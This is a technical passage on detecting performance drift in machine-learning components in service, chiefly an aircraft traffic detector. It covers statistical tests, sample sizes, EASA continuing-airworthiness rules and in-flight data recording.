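In the earlier example, the traffic detector missed 200 aircraft in 10,000 test cases, which gives a *U* of about 2.3%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm threshold is 3.3%. The miss rate at the flying school was 4.65%. With *δ* at 5%, even the best possible test of this kind would need about 1,450 labelled cases on average to raise the alarm. With no tolerance it would need about 390, but it would also raise alarms about increases too small to matter.

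Because the test averages over all cases since entry into service, it reacts slowly to a late change. If the detector first handled 10,000 cases with the approved miss rate of 2%, the average would not reach 3.3% until about 9,600 cases after the change. One solution is to start a new test with every case and raise an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. This weakens the guarantee. False alarms will eventually happen, but on average at least 1/*δ* cases pass before the first one.

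Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points and 50 runs for each kind of distortion. Moving the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm. Motion blur and zigzag lines drawn over the digits did not, though they look worse to a person. When artificial fog was added to photographs, only the densest of three levels was consistently harmful.

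### Why inputs alone are not enough

The correct outputs are often unavailable in service. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that drift in the inputs or in the model's outputs then serves as a proxy for performance.

That proxy fails completely if the correct output changes while *P*(*X*), the distribution of the inputs, stays the same. The probability that a test on inputs raises an alarm depends only on *P*(*X*), so the change does not affect it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, whether it uses a hundred inputs or a billion. Adding the model's outputs and confidence values does not help, because a frozen model calculates them from the same inputs. After the speed limit changed in Wales, for example, a model that relied on street lights would have been just as confident in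 the old answer.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) gradually changed the strength of the relationships between variables in a simulation based on a survey about mental health in the technology industry. They found classifier weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not reveal.

Some newer methods need fewer labels. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists one that works with a few true labels and another that uses a second model to estimate the errors of the first. If the second model uses only the inputs and the first model's outputs, it misses shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, just as input tests do. Many real shifts also change the inputs, so input tests are still useful as an early warning, but an input test that detects no change is not evidence that the error rate has stayed the same.

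### Where correct answers come from

A second sensor is the fastest source of labels for the traffic detector. If radar or a transponder signal shows an aircraft where the camera system reported nothing, software can record a miss within seconds.

Later tracking can supply other labels. An approaching aircraft gets larger in the image, so the network may miss it at three kilometres and detect it at two. Software can then follow the track backwards and mark the earlier images as misses. This doesn't work for an aircraft that the network never detects.

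People can label any image that the aircraft has stored, but the images may take weeks to reach them. If one image in a hundred contains another aircraft, reviewers must go through about 85,000 random images to find 850 that do. Reviewing only the images that led to an alert would be quicker, but would mostly reveal false alarms rather than missed aircraft.

Labels from a convenient source can also give the wrong error rate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that calculating error only where labels exist introduces selection bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the aircraft a detector encounters have transponders, and that it misses 1% of these and 6% of the rest, which are mainly gliders and drones. The true miss rate is 2%, but the rate calculated from transponder labels is 1%. If the miss rate for aircraft without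 transponders doubles, the true rate rises to 3.2% and the calculated rate stays at 1%.

Any delay in getting labels adds directly to the time before an alarm. If labels take three months, today's test result reflects the detector's performance three months ago, and a seasonal problem may be over before anyone can measure it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites delayed and incomplete feedback as the reason to test how a model performs under observed shifts without waiting for current labels.

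### How many labelled cases a drift test needs

Let *p*₀ be the approved miss rate and *p*₁ the higher rate that the test should detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the increase (its power), the usual approximation for the number of labelled cases is:

*n* ≈ [ ( 1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

For an increase from 1% to 2%, this gives about 800 cases. An exact binomial calculation gives slightly more. With 848 cases and an alarm at 14 or more misses, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5% and the power is 79.9%. Because misses come in whole numbers, the test first reaches 80% power at 905 cases, with an alarm at 15 or more misses.

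For an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the approximation gives about 800,000 cases, and an exact calculation about 900,000. The test needs roughly the same number of misses as before, but each miss is now a thousand times rarer. The size of the increase matters as well:

| Approved miss rate | Miss rate in service | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 2% | 905 |
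| 1% | 1.1% | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | about 900,000 |

A fleet that produces 500 labelled encounters a week could detect the increase from 1% to 2% in two weeks. It would need more than thirty years to detect the increase in the last row. Monitoring therefore detects severe failures quickly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports a similar result for tests that run continuously, with a shorter expected delay when the shift is more harmful. Small increases, and increases in very low error rates, can go undetected for most of a product's life.

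These figures apply to a single test on independent cases when the approved rate is known exactly. Testing repeatedly requires more cases, as does any uncertainty in the approved rate.

Tests on inputs can be much faster if someone has recorded the right parameter. At the flying school, the share of cases with low sun rose from 5% to 30%. An input test could detect this change from 14 cases, with the same error rates and no labels. Detecting the resulting rise in the miss rate, from 2% to 4.65%, would take about 240 labelled cases. After the input test raised an alarm, though, someone would still have to find out whether low sun does any harm.

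Priye and colleagues measured how well a monitor works with few labels, using five models that classify what a user is asking for and 30 repetitions per model. They simulated a change in the correct outputs by turning a fraction of the confident, correct results into errors without changing the inputs. The monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints, with labels for 5% of the traffic and a correction for repeated testing. When the fraction was 2.5%, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

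How bad this is depends on what counts as a probe. If a probe is any request that passes through the system, 2,000 probes produce about 100 labels. Those would contain only two or three of the added errors, so hardly any test could do well. If every probe has a label, the monitor performed badly despite having plenty of data. In either case, the system had answered most of the affected requests before any alarm.

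Recovery was also difficult, even after detection. When the fraction was 5%, Priye and colleagues could use new labels to bring the share of correct answers back up to 91%, but only if the system declined about half of all requests. At 10%, no setting met the target.

### Unfamiliar inputs or unsafe outcomes

Inputs that differ from the training data are worth monitoring because the approval evidence does not support the component's outputs on them, even when those outputs are correct. Cima and colleagues consider out-of-distribution detection an essential part of the safety case for this reason. Such detection also needs no labels and no list of possible failures.

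Critics reply that an input's novelty is a poor guide to whether the model will get it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. In their experiments on popular datasets, ranking monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) similarly found that, in medical imaging, detectors based on features were better than those based on the model's confidence at recognising unfamiliar images, but worse at recognising failures.

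Networks can also fail on familiar images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and produce a confident output even though the internal features the network normally relies on are absent. The paper proposes checking for those features directly and discarding the output if they are missing. This check resembles a novelty detector, but it is tied to what the model uses for its answer.

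Lin and Lee monitor the safety property itself. Their example monitor, for simulated self-driving vehicles among fixed and moving obstacles, predicts the vehicle's path and calculates how far that path is from breaking a rule, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. It then puts an interval around this margin using adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the interval when recent predictions have been wrong. If the interval includes a violation, the monitor raises an alarm. Lin and Lee report that it caught most violations in time even when the data had shifted, and that updating the path predictor during operation reduced false alarms. The guarantee behind the intervals holds under any shift, but only as an average over time, so the monitor can still be wrong when conditions change.

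Lin and Lee accept that a safety monitor must itself keep working under distribution shift. This is a serious difficulty for the traffic detector, whose monitor needs the distance to other aircraft. If the network is the only source for that distance, the monitor will also miss any aircraft that the network misses. Cima and colleagues make the related objection that recognising an unsafe situation may take a system as complex as the one it checks, in which case the effort might be better spent on the original system.

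Property monitoring is much more convincing when an independent measurement exists. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental system that uses a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. Satellite and inertial navigation measure how far the aircraft has strayed, and conventional image processing finds the line separately, so the monitor can stop the aircraft without relying on the network. The design also includes an out-of-distribution detector, but the developers did not trust it to enforce safety. The taxiing aircraft can also simply stop, whereas a pilot warned by a traffic detector's monitor still has to look for traffic unaided.

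## Continuing airworthiness rules applied to learned functions

An onboard monitor can warn the pilot of one aircraft, but if a detector has got worse in every aircraft that carries it, somebody also has to notice, decide whether the change is dangerous and order a remedy. Aviation has had rules for this for decades. These rules are part of continuing airworthiness, the processes that keep an aircraft safe to operate throughout its life. In the EU, Part 21, an annex to Regulation 748/2012, sets out the approval holder's duties.

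### From an occurrence to a binding order

For learned functions, EASA starts from the existing Part 21 requirements. Under point 21.A.3A, the approval holder must run a system that collects, investigates and analyses reports of failures, malfunctions, defects and other occurrences. The holder must report a possible unsafe condition to EASA within 72 hours of identifying it, then investigate the cause and tell EASA what correction it proposes.

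Under point 21.A.3B, EASA decides whether an unsafe condition exists and whether other aircraft are likely to have or develop it. If so, EASA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that states what operators must do and by when. A directive might require operators to carry out an inspection within 50 flight hours, replace a part or stop using a function.

The US rules work similarly. Under 14 CFR 21.3, the approval holder must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. Under Part 39, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design, and nobody may operate an aircraft that does not comply with the directive. Airlines have their own reporting duties, but reporting defects is voluntary for private owners and most flying schools.

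### Why drift may not start the process

Continuing airworthiness rules depend on someone noticing an event and reporting it. People notice a cracked bracket or a failed engine, and a series of reports reveals a trend. When a traffic detector's performance drifts, however, most of the aircraft it misses also go unnoticed by people, so the number of reports might not change even if the miss rate doubles.

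The US list of reportable occurrences has thirteen entries, including fires caused by equipment, engine failures and broken propeller blades. It does not include a detector that misses aircraft more often than it used to. The EU wording includes "other occurrence", which is broad enough to cover drift, but the approval holder has to know about the drift before reporting it.

Severity also limits the use of airworthiness directives. EASA's guidance on 21.A.3B describes an unsafe condition in terms of deaths, serious injuries or a large reduction in safety margins, which roughly matches the top two severity classes, catastrophic and hazardous. EASA's initial limit keeps learned components out of functions whose failure could have such effects. Even a confirmed doubling of the miss rate would therefore not normally justify a directive, unless the original classification was too low. The approval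 holder would have to deal with most drift under its own procedures.

Regulators can act on a change in the environment even when the equipment stays the same. In December 2021, before US phone companies switched on 5G transmitters at frequencies close to those of aircraft radio altimeters, the FAA issued directives that banned certain low-visibility landings wherever interference was likely. The altimeters had not changed, and the FAA acted on tests and analysis rather than on an accident. But the phone companies had announced when and where they would start transmitting. A learned function's environment can change without any announcement, for example when a flying school begins to fly mostly towards a low sun.

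### Limits that the applicant sets in advance

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper makes the applicant decide before approval what would count as a problem. Under Objective SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods "to guarantee that design assumptions hold". Objective SA-02 covers which data to record. "Guarantee" is too strong, because a threshold can reveal that an assumption has failed but can't keep it true. Still, fixing the figures in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result later.

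EASA notes that air traffic service providers must already specify monitoring criteria whenever they change their systems, then use those criteria to check that the service stays safe. SA-03 would apply a similar duty to equipment aboard aircraft.

EASA leaves the numbers to the applicant, but suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service to see how much of the safety margin is left. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft with the traffic detector meets another on a conflicting course once per 1,000 flight hours, and the safety assessment allows the detector to miss one of these aircraft per 25,000 hours. At the approved miss rate of 2%, it misses one per 50,000 hours, so the margin is a factor of two. A miss rate of 4% would leave no margin. At the flying school's rate of 4.65%, it misses one per about 21,500 hours, which is more often than the assessment allows.

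The applicant could then fill in SA-03 as follows:

- **Metric:** the share of other aircraft that the detector misses, among encounters where the correct answer is known.
- **Target value:** 2%.
- **Evaluation period:** 1,000 flight hours, assuming that these supply 450 labelled and independent encounters.
- **Threshold:** 15 misses out of 450.

If the miss rate is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm in one period is 4%. If the miss rate has risen to 4%, the chance of an alarm is 80%.

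Somebody has to be responsible for checking a threshold, so provision ORG-03 calls for an "AI continuous safety assessment" process in the approval holder's organisation, based on operational data and in-service events. The organisation has to look for trends that might reduce the safety margin and fix the problems it finds. EASA expects the change to affect almost every process in a design organisation, including record-keeping, occurrence reporting and the classification of design changes. A company with a design organisation approval would have to get its revised procedures accepted before applying to certify the product.

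*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which combines a standards review with expert interviews, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes that developers and operators devise themselves. EASA expects best practice to emerge from experience in service, so the first approval holders will have to work out much of it.

### Drift as a hidden failure

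For aircraft, EASA suggests one tool for SA-03, the candidate certification maintenance requirement (CCMR). Some failures stay hidden until a second failure exposes them. For example, a standby generator can be dead for months before the main generator fails and the backup is needed. If the safety analysis shows that such a combination would be hazardous or catastrophic, the applicant proposes a scheduled check. The check remains a "candidate" until the maker and the authority agree that ordinary maintenance is not enough. It then becomes a certification maintenance requirement, which operators must carry out. *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (Rajamani, 2025) describes both the Airworthiness Limitations Section, the document that holds such mandatory tasks, and the much longer list of routine maintenance.

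The method fits drift because drift is also a fault that nobody sees until someone checks. To see what a check would achieve, suppose that drift begins on average once per 20,000 flight hours, that somebody checks for it every 1,000 hours, and that each check has an 80% chance of detecting it.

Drift can begin at any point between two checks, so the next check comes 500 hours later on average. One time in five, that check misses the drift, which then continues for another 1,000 hours, and the same can happen at each later check. The expected number of missed checks is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which adds 250 hours. With *T* for the interval between checks and *p* for the chance of detection:

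Mean undetected time = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p* = 500 + 250 = 750 hours

The aircraft therefore spends 750 of every 20,750 hours, or 3.6%, with undetected drift. If the miss rate doubles during these hours, the number of aircraft missed over the whole cycle rises by 3.6%. On these assumptions, modest drift in a single aircraft has little effect.

### Where the comparison fails

The calculation treats the check like an inspection of a generator, which either works or doesn't when inspected. A mechanic can't detect drift this way, because the model itself has not changed. Photographing a test card could reveal a scratched lens or a failing camera, but not a change in traffic or light. The check has to use encounters from service, which accumulate slowly.

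This makes the figure of 750 hours too low. If the drift began halfway through the interval, half the encounters in the first check would predate it. With 450 encounters and a threshold of 15 misses, that check would catch a doubling of the miss rate only about 39% of the time, and the mean undetected time would rise to about 1,260 hours. Checking a generator twice as often halves the time a failure goes undetected, but checking the detector twice as often, every 500 hours, leaves only 225 encounters per check. With a suitable threshold (9 misses), the mean undetected time falls only to about 930 hours, and false alarms nearly double.

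A drift that escapes one check might also escape every later one. The formula assumes that each later check has the same 80% chance of catching it, which is reasonable if the first check missed it by chance. But if the labels come from transponders and the detector has got worse only at detecting gliders without them, every check will miss the drift. Suppose the first check catches four drifts in five, and the rest continue undetected for the remaining 10,000 hours of the aircraft's life. The mean undetected time is then about 2,400 hours, and more frequent checks would barely reduce it.

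The onset rate of once per 20,000 hours is also a guess. Engineers can base a generator's failure rate on records from thousands of similar units, but nobody has such records for changes in light, traffic or customers' habits.

The most serious difference is that generators fail one at a time, whereas drift can affect a whole fleet at once. In a fleet of 200 aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year, about seven would have undetected drift at any moment if it occurred independently in each. If it occurred in all of them together, the average would be the same, but the fleet might go decades without drift, and then all 200 aircraft would fly with it undetected for eighteen months, or 750 flight hours each.

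Shared drift increases the danger in a way the average does not show. When two aircraft with the detector approach each other, each is a backup for the other. If drift is independent, the chance that both detectors have drifted is 3.6% of 3.6%, or 0.13%. If drift is shared, the chance is 3.6%, about 28 times higher. Multiplying the two probabilities, as engineers do for separate generators, would then badly underestimate the risk.

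One advantage of shared drift is that the approval holder can pool data. The fleet of 200 aircraft flies 1,000 hours in less than four days. By the simple formula, a check based on each 1,000 fleet hours would find shared drift after 750 fleet hours, or less than four hours per aircraft. Delays in labelling would then account for most of the wait. With about a hundred checks a year and a 4% false-alarm rate, the approval holder would also have to accept about four false alarms a year or use a stricter threshold.

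However, pooling can hide a local problem. If the flying school has ten of the 200 aircraft and its miss rate is 4.65% while everyone else's is 2%, the fleet average is 2.1%, which is unlikely to trigger an alarm. The approval holder therefore needs to test the pooled data for shared drift and also break them down by operator, region and aircraft.

Certification maintenance requirements also do not formally fit learned components. The guidance for large aeroplanes uses them for hidden failures that contribute to hazardous or catastrophic conditions, and EASA's limit for learned components is below those levels. EASA could still borrow the method for level C functions, as its phrase "a CCMR approach" suggests, but an applicant could reasonably ask why a less dangerous function should need a check designed for more dangerous ones. One good answer is that the approval holder has few other ways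 to oblige operators to send the data.

### Who supplies the data

Approval holders have duties under Part 21, but they depend on operators for nearly all the evidence. Pilots also have a say in how their data is used. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that manufacturers must not aggregate pilots' data for commercial purposes and that nobody should use it to punish pilots. The association wants any use of the data to require collective consent, and it wants the people who generate the data to share the commercial benefit.

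This objection concerns who controls the data, but the same association wants continuous performance monitoring of AI on a par with other safety-critical systems. Airlines already have a working precedent in the non-punitive flight data monitoring programmes that EU rules require for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. The detector could also do most of the counting on board, so that the approval holder receives totals rather than recordings of individual flights. Investigators and reviewers would still need some of the images.

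A mandatory check would oblige operators to take part. If the airworthiness limitations required a data download every 1,000 hours, an operator that refused would be in breach of them. For an advisory detector, the rule could require the operator to switch it off until the data arrive, and the pilot would rely on looking out of the window, as before. Owners of light aircraft might not buy a product with this condition.

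A data download is an unusual maintenance task because the analysis takes place on a computer on the ground. Rajamani describes the same difficulty with health monitoring systems, which use sensor data to detect wear in engines and other parts. Regulators have found these systems hard to deal with because they are split between the aircraft and the ground and often rely on ordinary commercial computers. Recent guidance has made this easier, and Rajamani reports that the industry now has a procedure for replacing a scheduled maintenance task with an automated one. But he also notes that the most direct way to validate such a system is to disassemble the part and inspect it. This method can't confirm whether a learned function has failed to detect an aircraft, because there is no part to inspect.

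Small fleets are another common concern because they take longer to detect drift, although they fly the same total hours before detecting it. Ten aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year take more than ten weeks to fly 1,000 hours, so an evaluation period that suits an airline could leave a small operator with drift for a long time. But a fleet of ten and a fleet of 200 both fly 750 hours on average before a pooled check finds shared drift. The smaller fleet takes twenty times as long to fly those hours but does not encounter more aircraft. This argument fails if the detector serves several small fleets in very different conditions, because pooling would then mix their data. Even when the argument holds, a pilot in the smaller fleet flies twenty times as many hours with the fault.

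The lack of labels is a harder problem. Some SA-03 metrics do not need labels. EASA wants data on whether assumptions about the operational design domain still hold, so an approval holder could, for example, set a threshold for the share of flights with low sun. But metrics based on inputs cannot reveal every kind of drift. The approval holder therefore also needs a source of labels, such as a second sensor or staged encounters with a cooperating aircraft, and has to pay for it throughout the product's life.

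### What is law and what is still a draft

EASA's additions are not yet binding. Issue 02 is guidance that EASA can apply to an individual project, for instance by writing it into that product's certification terms. The binding rules are still those in Part 21.

NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, is the first step towards changing this. According to EASA's description, quoted by Halldale, the proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The indicators and deviations closely resemble the metrics and thresholds of SA-03. The description does not mention evaluation periods or maintenance checks, which would fit better in rules for specific parts of aviation than in a general framework.

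Those specific rules do not exist yet. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, bases the work on Issue 02 and divides it into a general framework and later adaptations for each area. EASA intends to amend regulations including 748/2012, which contains Part 21, and 1321/2014, which covers the maintenance side of continuing airworthiness. Until those amendments exist, the general framework is not directly connected to the duty to report an unsafe condition or to the power to issue a directive.

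The comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas. Slides by EASA's David Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give 2024 to 2027 as the dates for this phase of the work.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper is also a draft, and would still be guidance if EASA adopted it. The consultation on it has closed. EASA mentioned no change to SA-03 or ORG-03 in its announcement, but the draft's extension to operations with a remote human or none matters for monitoring. With no pilot aboard, nobody can look out of the window and notice an aircraft that the detector missed. The reports that feed 21.A.3A would become even rarer, and automated monitoring would have to make up for the loss.

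### The first certified systems

Daedalean's traffic detector has been the leading candidate for the first certified learned function in a cockpit, but its expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave the date as early 2025. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the company expected certification by the end of the year. EASA and the FAA were working together on two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both at level C. The agencies had completed two of the four planned audits.

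In October 2025, the pilots' organisation AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that his company's project was the first to try the new certification concepts in practice. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said a traffic-detection system might be certified in early 2026, according to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

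There is no confirmed report that a learned function has been approved for use in a cockpit. AVweb's September 2026 article on EASA's AI conference says developers demonstrated a cockpit decision aid and other systems, but it mentions no certified system. An approval without much publicity is possible, but it would be odd for a company to keep quiet about the first use of a learned function in a cockpit.

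In July 2026 EASA approved a system for Embraer's E-Jet E2 family that warns pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway. This could be mistaken for the first approval of an AI application, because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first ones to be in warning systems of this kind, with traffic detection to follow. But Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026), in *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*, describes algorithms that use speed, weight, flap setting, braking capacity and runway condition to calculate whether enough runway remains. Conventional formulas can do that, and the article does not mention machine learning.

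The only public indication of what monitoring the first approval will require is Soudain's comment that continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detector in service. CAPA's summary of the comment gives no metric, threshold or evaluation period.

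## Recording data in aircraft and vehicles to find new conditions

The thresholds in SA-03 cover only quantities chosen before approval. The next problem may come from a condition nobody listed, such as paragliders against bright cloud, and engineers can discover that condition only if an aircraft has recorded data that show it.

Most recorders in aircraft and cars are there to help explain accidents. An investigator knows roughly when the accident happened, so the recorder can keep only the last few seconds or hours of data. Someone searching for new conditions doesn't know when they occurred. If the traffic detector misses a paraglider that passes at a safe distance, nothing else about the flight is unusual, and the recorder soon overwrites any evidence of the miss.

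### What aircraft store today

Large aeroplanes and helicopters carry two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of parameters such as altitude, airspeed, heading and control positions. The cockpit voice recorder keeps two hours of sound on many older aircraft and 25 hours on newer large ones. Neither records video of the view outside. A common rate for flight data is 1,024 12-bit values per second, which adds up to 138 megabytes in 25 hours, while a modest video camera can produce that much in 1.3 seconds.

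In flight data monitoring, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), an airline records parameters throughout each flight, collects them routinely, and runs software that checks them for abnormal values or departures from procedure. The airline uses the results to identify hazards and check whether its remedies work. Most light aircraft are exempt from flight data monitoring.

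The software finds only what someone has programmed it to look for. After a serious incident with an Airbus A340 at Bogotá in March 2017, French investigators recommended that EASA make sure European airlines' programmes include indicators for take-off performance, and at the very least for long take-offs. An airline that adds such an indicator can also apply it to old flights if it has kept the parameters. It could not search old flights for paragliders this way, because the parameters contain no images. Even if the airline also recorded the detector's outputs, a flight past a paraglider that the detector missed would produce the same record as a flight through empty sky.

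### What EASA wants applicants to record

Under Objective SA-02, the applicant identifies the data that continuous safety assessment will need. According to EASA, these data are used to detect events and trends that might erode the safety margin, such as encounters in which a pilot saw an aircraft that the camera missed. They are also used to check that design assumptions still hold, especially those about the operational design domain (ODD). For the traffic detector, checking these assumptions means recording conditions such as sun angle, height and background, even on flights where nothing went wrong.

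Objective EXP-09 in EASA's guidance on explainability covers the means of recording and retrieving the data. Recording should start automatically when the system starts and continue until the system stops. For monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation, and trends over longer periods. For accident investigation, EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the full sequence of inputs and outputs, stored in a crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power. One recording system may serve several purposes, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one inside the AI-based system.

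Because a vision system's inputs are images, a literal reading of "inputs" in the guidance would have a light aircraft carry crash-protected image storage, which even most airliners lack. EXP-09 also relies on something to recognise a deviation, so an applicant could satisfy the wording on deviations with detailed records of every detected fault and still have no image of an aircraft that the detector missed.

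### Event data recorders and automated driving

Cars have separate recorders for crashes and for automated driving. UN Regulation 160 covers the crash recorder, called the event data recorder. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), mainly to show whether the driver or the system was in control.

| Recorder | What starts a recording | What it stores | How much it keeps |
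|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (Regulation 160) | A change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or similar device | Speed, braking, steering, seat-belt use and crash forces | About five seconds before the impact and a fraction of a second after it |
| DSSAD (Regulation 157) | Switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, a driver override, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a serious failure | The type of event, its reason, and the date and time | 2,500 entries, meant to cover six months of use |

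When an airbag fires, the event data recorder locks its record so that a later event cannot overwrite it. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. The regulations for these two recorders do not require images. If an automated car asks its driver to take over because it has met a lorry carrying traffic lights, the DSSAD stores the time of the request and a general reason such as "unplanned event", so an engineer cannot tell from the entry that traffic lights were involved.

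On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the regulation is numbered 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must monitor and report performance continuously, and every vehicle must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD).

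The new regulation may also add images to these records. A proposed change to the draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. With these images, the engineer could see the load of traffic lights. But the vehicle would still save nothing if it failed to detect a cyclist and drove past without a triggering event.

Some details were still undecided in the months around adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that in February the UN working group postponed its decision on event data recorders for automated vehicles because they overlap with the DSSAD. The group had also not decided whether storage must resist fire. In May, it was planning guidance for July on who gets access to the data and what "readily accessible" means (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

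### Too much video to keep

The obvious way to avoid missing anything is to record everything. A colour camera with 1920 by 1200 pixels produces 2.3 million pixels per frame, at three bytes each. At 15 frames a second:

1920 × 1200 × 3 bytes × 15 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 373 gigabytes an hour

Sending one hour of this data over a mobile connection of 20 megabits a second would take 41 hours. The traffic detector's 12-megapixel camera would produce about 1.9 terabytes an hour at the same frame rate. A fleet of 200 aircraft with this camera, each flying 500 hours a year, would produce 194 petabytes a year.

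Ordinary video compression can reduce the smaller camera's stream to about 4 gigabytes an hour, but it discards detail that a viewer would hardly notice. A distant aircraft may occupy only a few pixels, and the mammography cases show that a barely visible change in sharpness can alter a model's output. An engineer who runs the network on the compressed copy may therefore get a different result from the one in flight. As a compromise, the recorder could keep compressed video of the whole scene and an exact copy of the part that matters. A tile of 512 by 512 pixels is 0.8 megabytes, compared with 36 megabytes for the detector's full image.

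Recording must still be selective. A typical design keeps the last several seconds of images in temporary memory and saves them permanently when a trigger fires. A trigger is a rule for which moments to save, such as "the driver brakes hard". The 14 seconds in the UN proposal would take up 1.5 gigabytes as uncompressed images from the smaller camera.

### One useful recording in a thousand

Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows something truly new, and an out-of-distribution detector serves as the trigger. It catches 95% of new frames and falsely flags 1% of ordinary ones. These are far better rates than the detectors described earlier achieved. In 100,000 frames, or just under two hours of video, it saves on average:

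- 0.95 new frames (95% of 1)
- 1,000 ordinary frames (1% of 99,999)

Only about one saved frame in 1,050 is new, so a reviewer who spends five seconds on each would need almost an hour and a half to find one. The trigger still helped, because it discarded 99% of the data and made new frames 95 times as common among the rest. For half of the saved frames to be new, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000, which is close to the rate at which new frames occur.

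Combining triggers can help if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a second trigger has the same error rates as the first, and the system saves a frame only when both fire. The pair catches 90% of new frames, and about one saved frame in 12 is useful. Waiting for the same trigger to fire on two successive frames helps much less, because frames a fifteenth of a second apart are nearly identical and whatever caused the first false alarm will usually cause another.

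### Better reasons to save a recording

A second sensor can supply labels quickly, and its disagreements with the camera are one of the best triggers for recording. However, these disagreements reveal only conditions that the second sensor handles better than the camera. A transponder receiver will not detect a paraglider that has no transponder, and fog can prevent both a camera and a laser scanner from detecting an object.

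Human reactions can also help find new conditions. When a driver takes over from an automated system, the car can save data from the preceding seconds. However, many takeovers have ordinary causes, such as the driver wanting to leave the motorway, and drivers do not react to hazards they have not noticed. This method does not work in driverless vehicles. A pilot is less likely to take over from an advisory display, but a button marked "missed traffic" would be a simple substitute.

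Manufacturers can use many triggers at once. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said in a 2021 talk that his team had written 221 of them to collect training data, including one for disagreement between radar and camera. In 2020 he had described searching the whole fleet for pictures of stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Engineers trained a rough detector for such signs and sent it to customers' cars, which returned matching images.

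A fleet-wide query can also cover past operation if each vehicle keeps a short numerical summary of every frame. A summary of 512 numbers at two bytes each takes one kilobyte, or 55 megabytes an hour instead of 373 gigabytes. Once someone has found a single paraglider, the approval holder can query every aircraft for the number of similar summaries it has recorded. The count would show whether the condition is common enough to matter, even though the images may have been deleted. The search always requires a first example, and it fails if the network produces nearly the same summary for a paraglider and a small aeroplane.

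Random sampling can supply that example without anyone knowing what to look for. If each of the fleet's 200 aircraft saves one random frame per minute, the fleet collects 6 million frames a year, of which about 60 show something new. Reviewing them at five seconds each takes 8,300 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time reviewers. With the same effort, reviewers could find about 5,700 frames showing something new among those the trigger saved.

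Random sampling is therefore a poor way to collect examples, but it is hard to replace as a check on the trigger. Engineers can run the trigger on the 60 new frames from the random sample. If it fires on 57, the claimed 95% detection rate is plausible. If it fires on only 15, it is missing about three-quarters of the frames it should catch, which engineers could not have learned from the trigger's own recordings. The check works only if the reviewers can recognise new conditions.

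### When the model is confidently wrong

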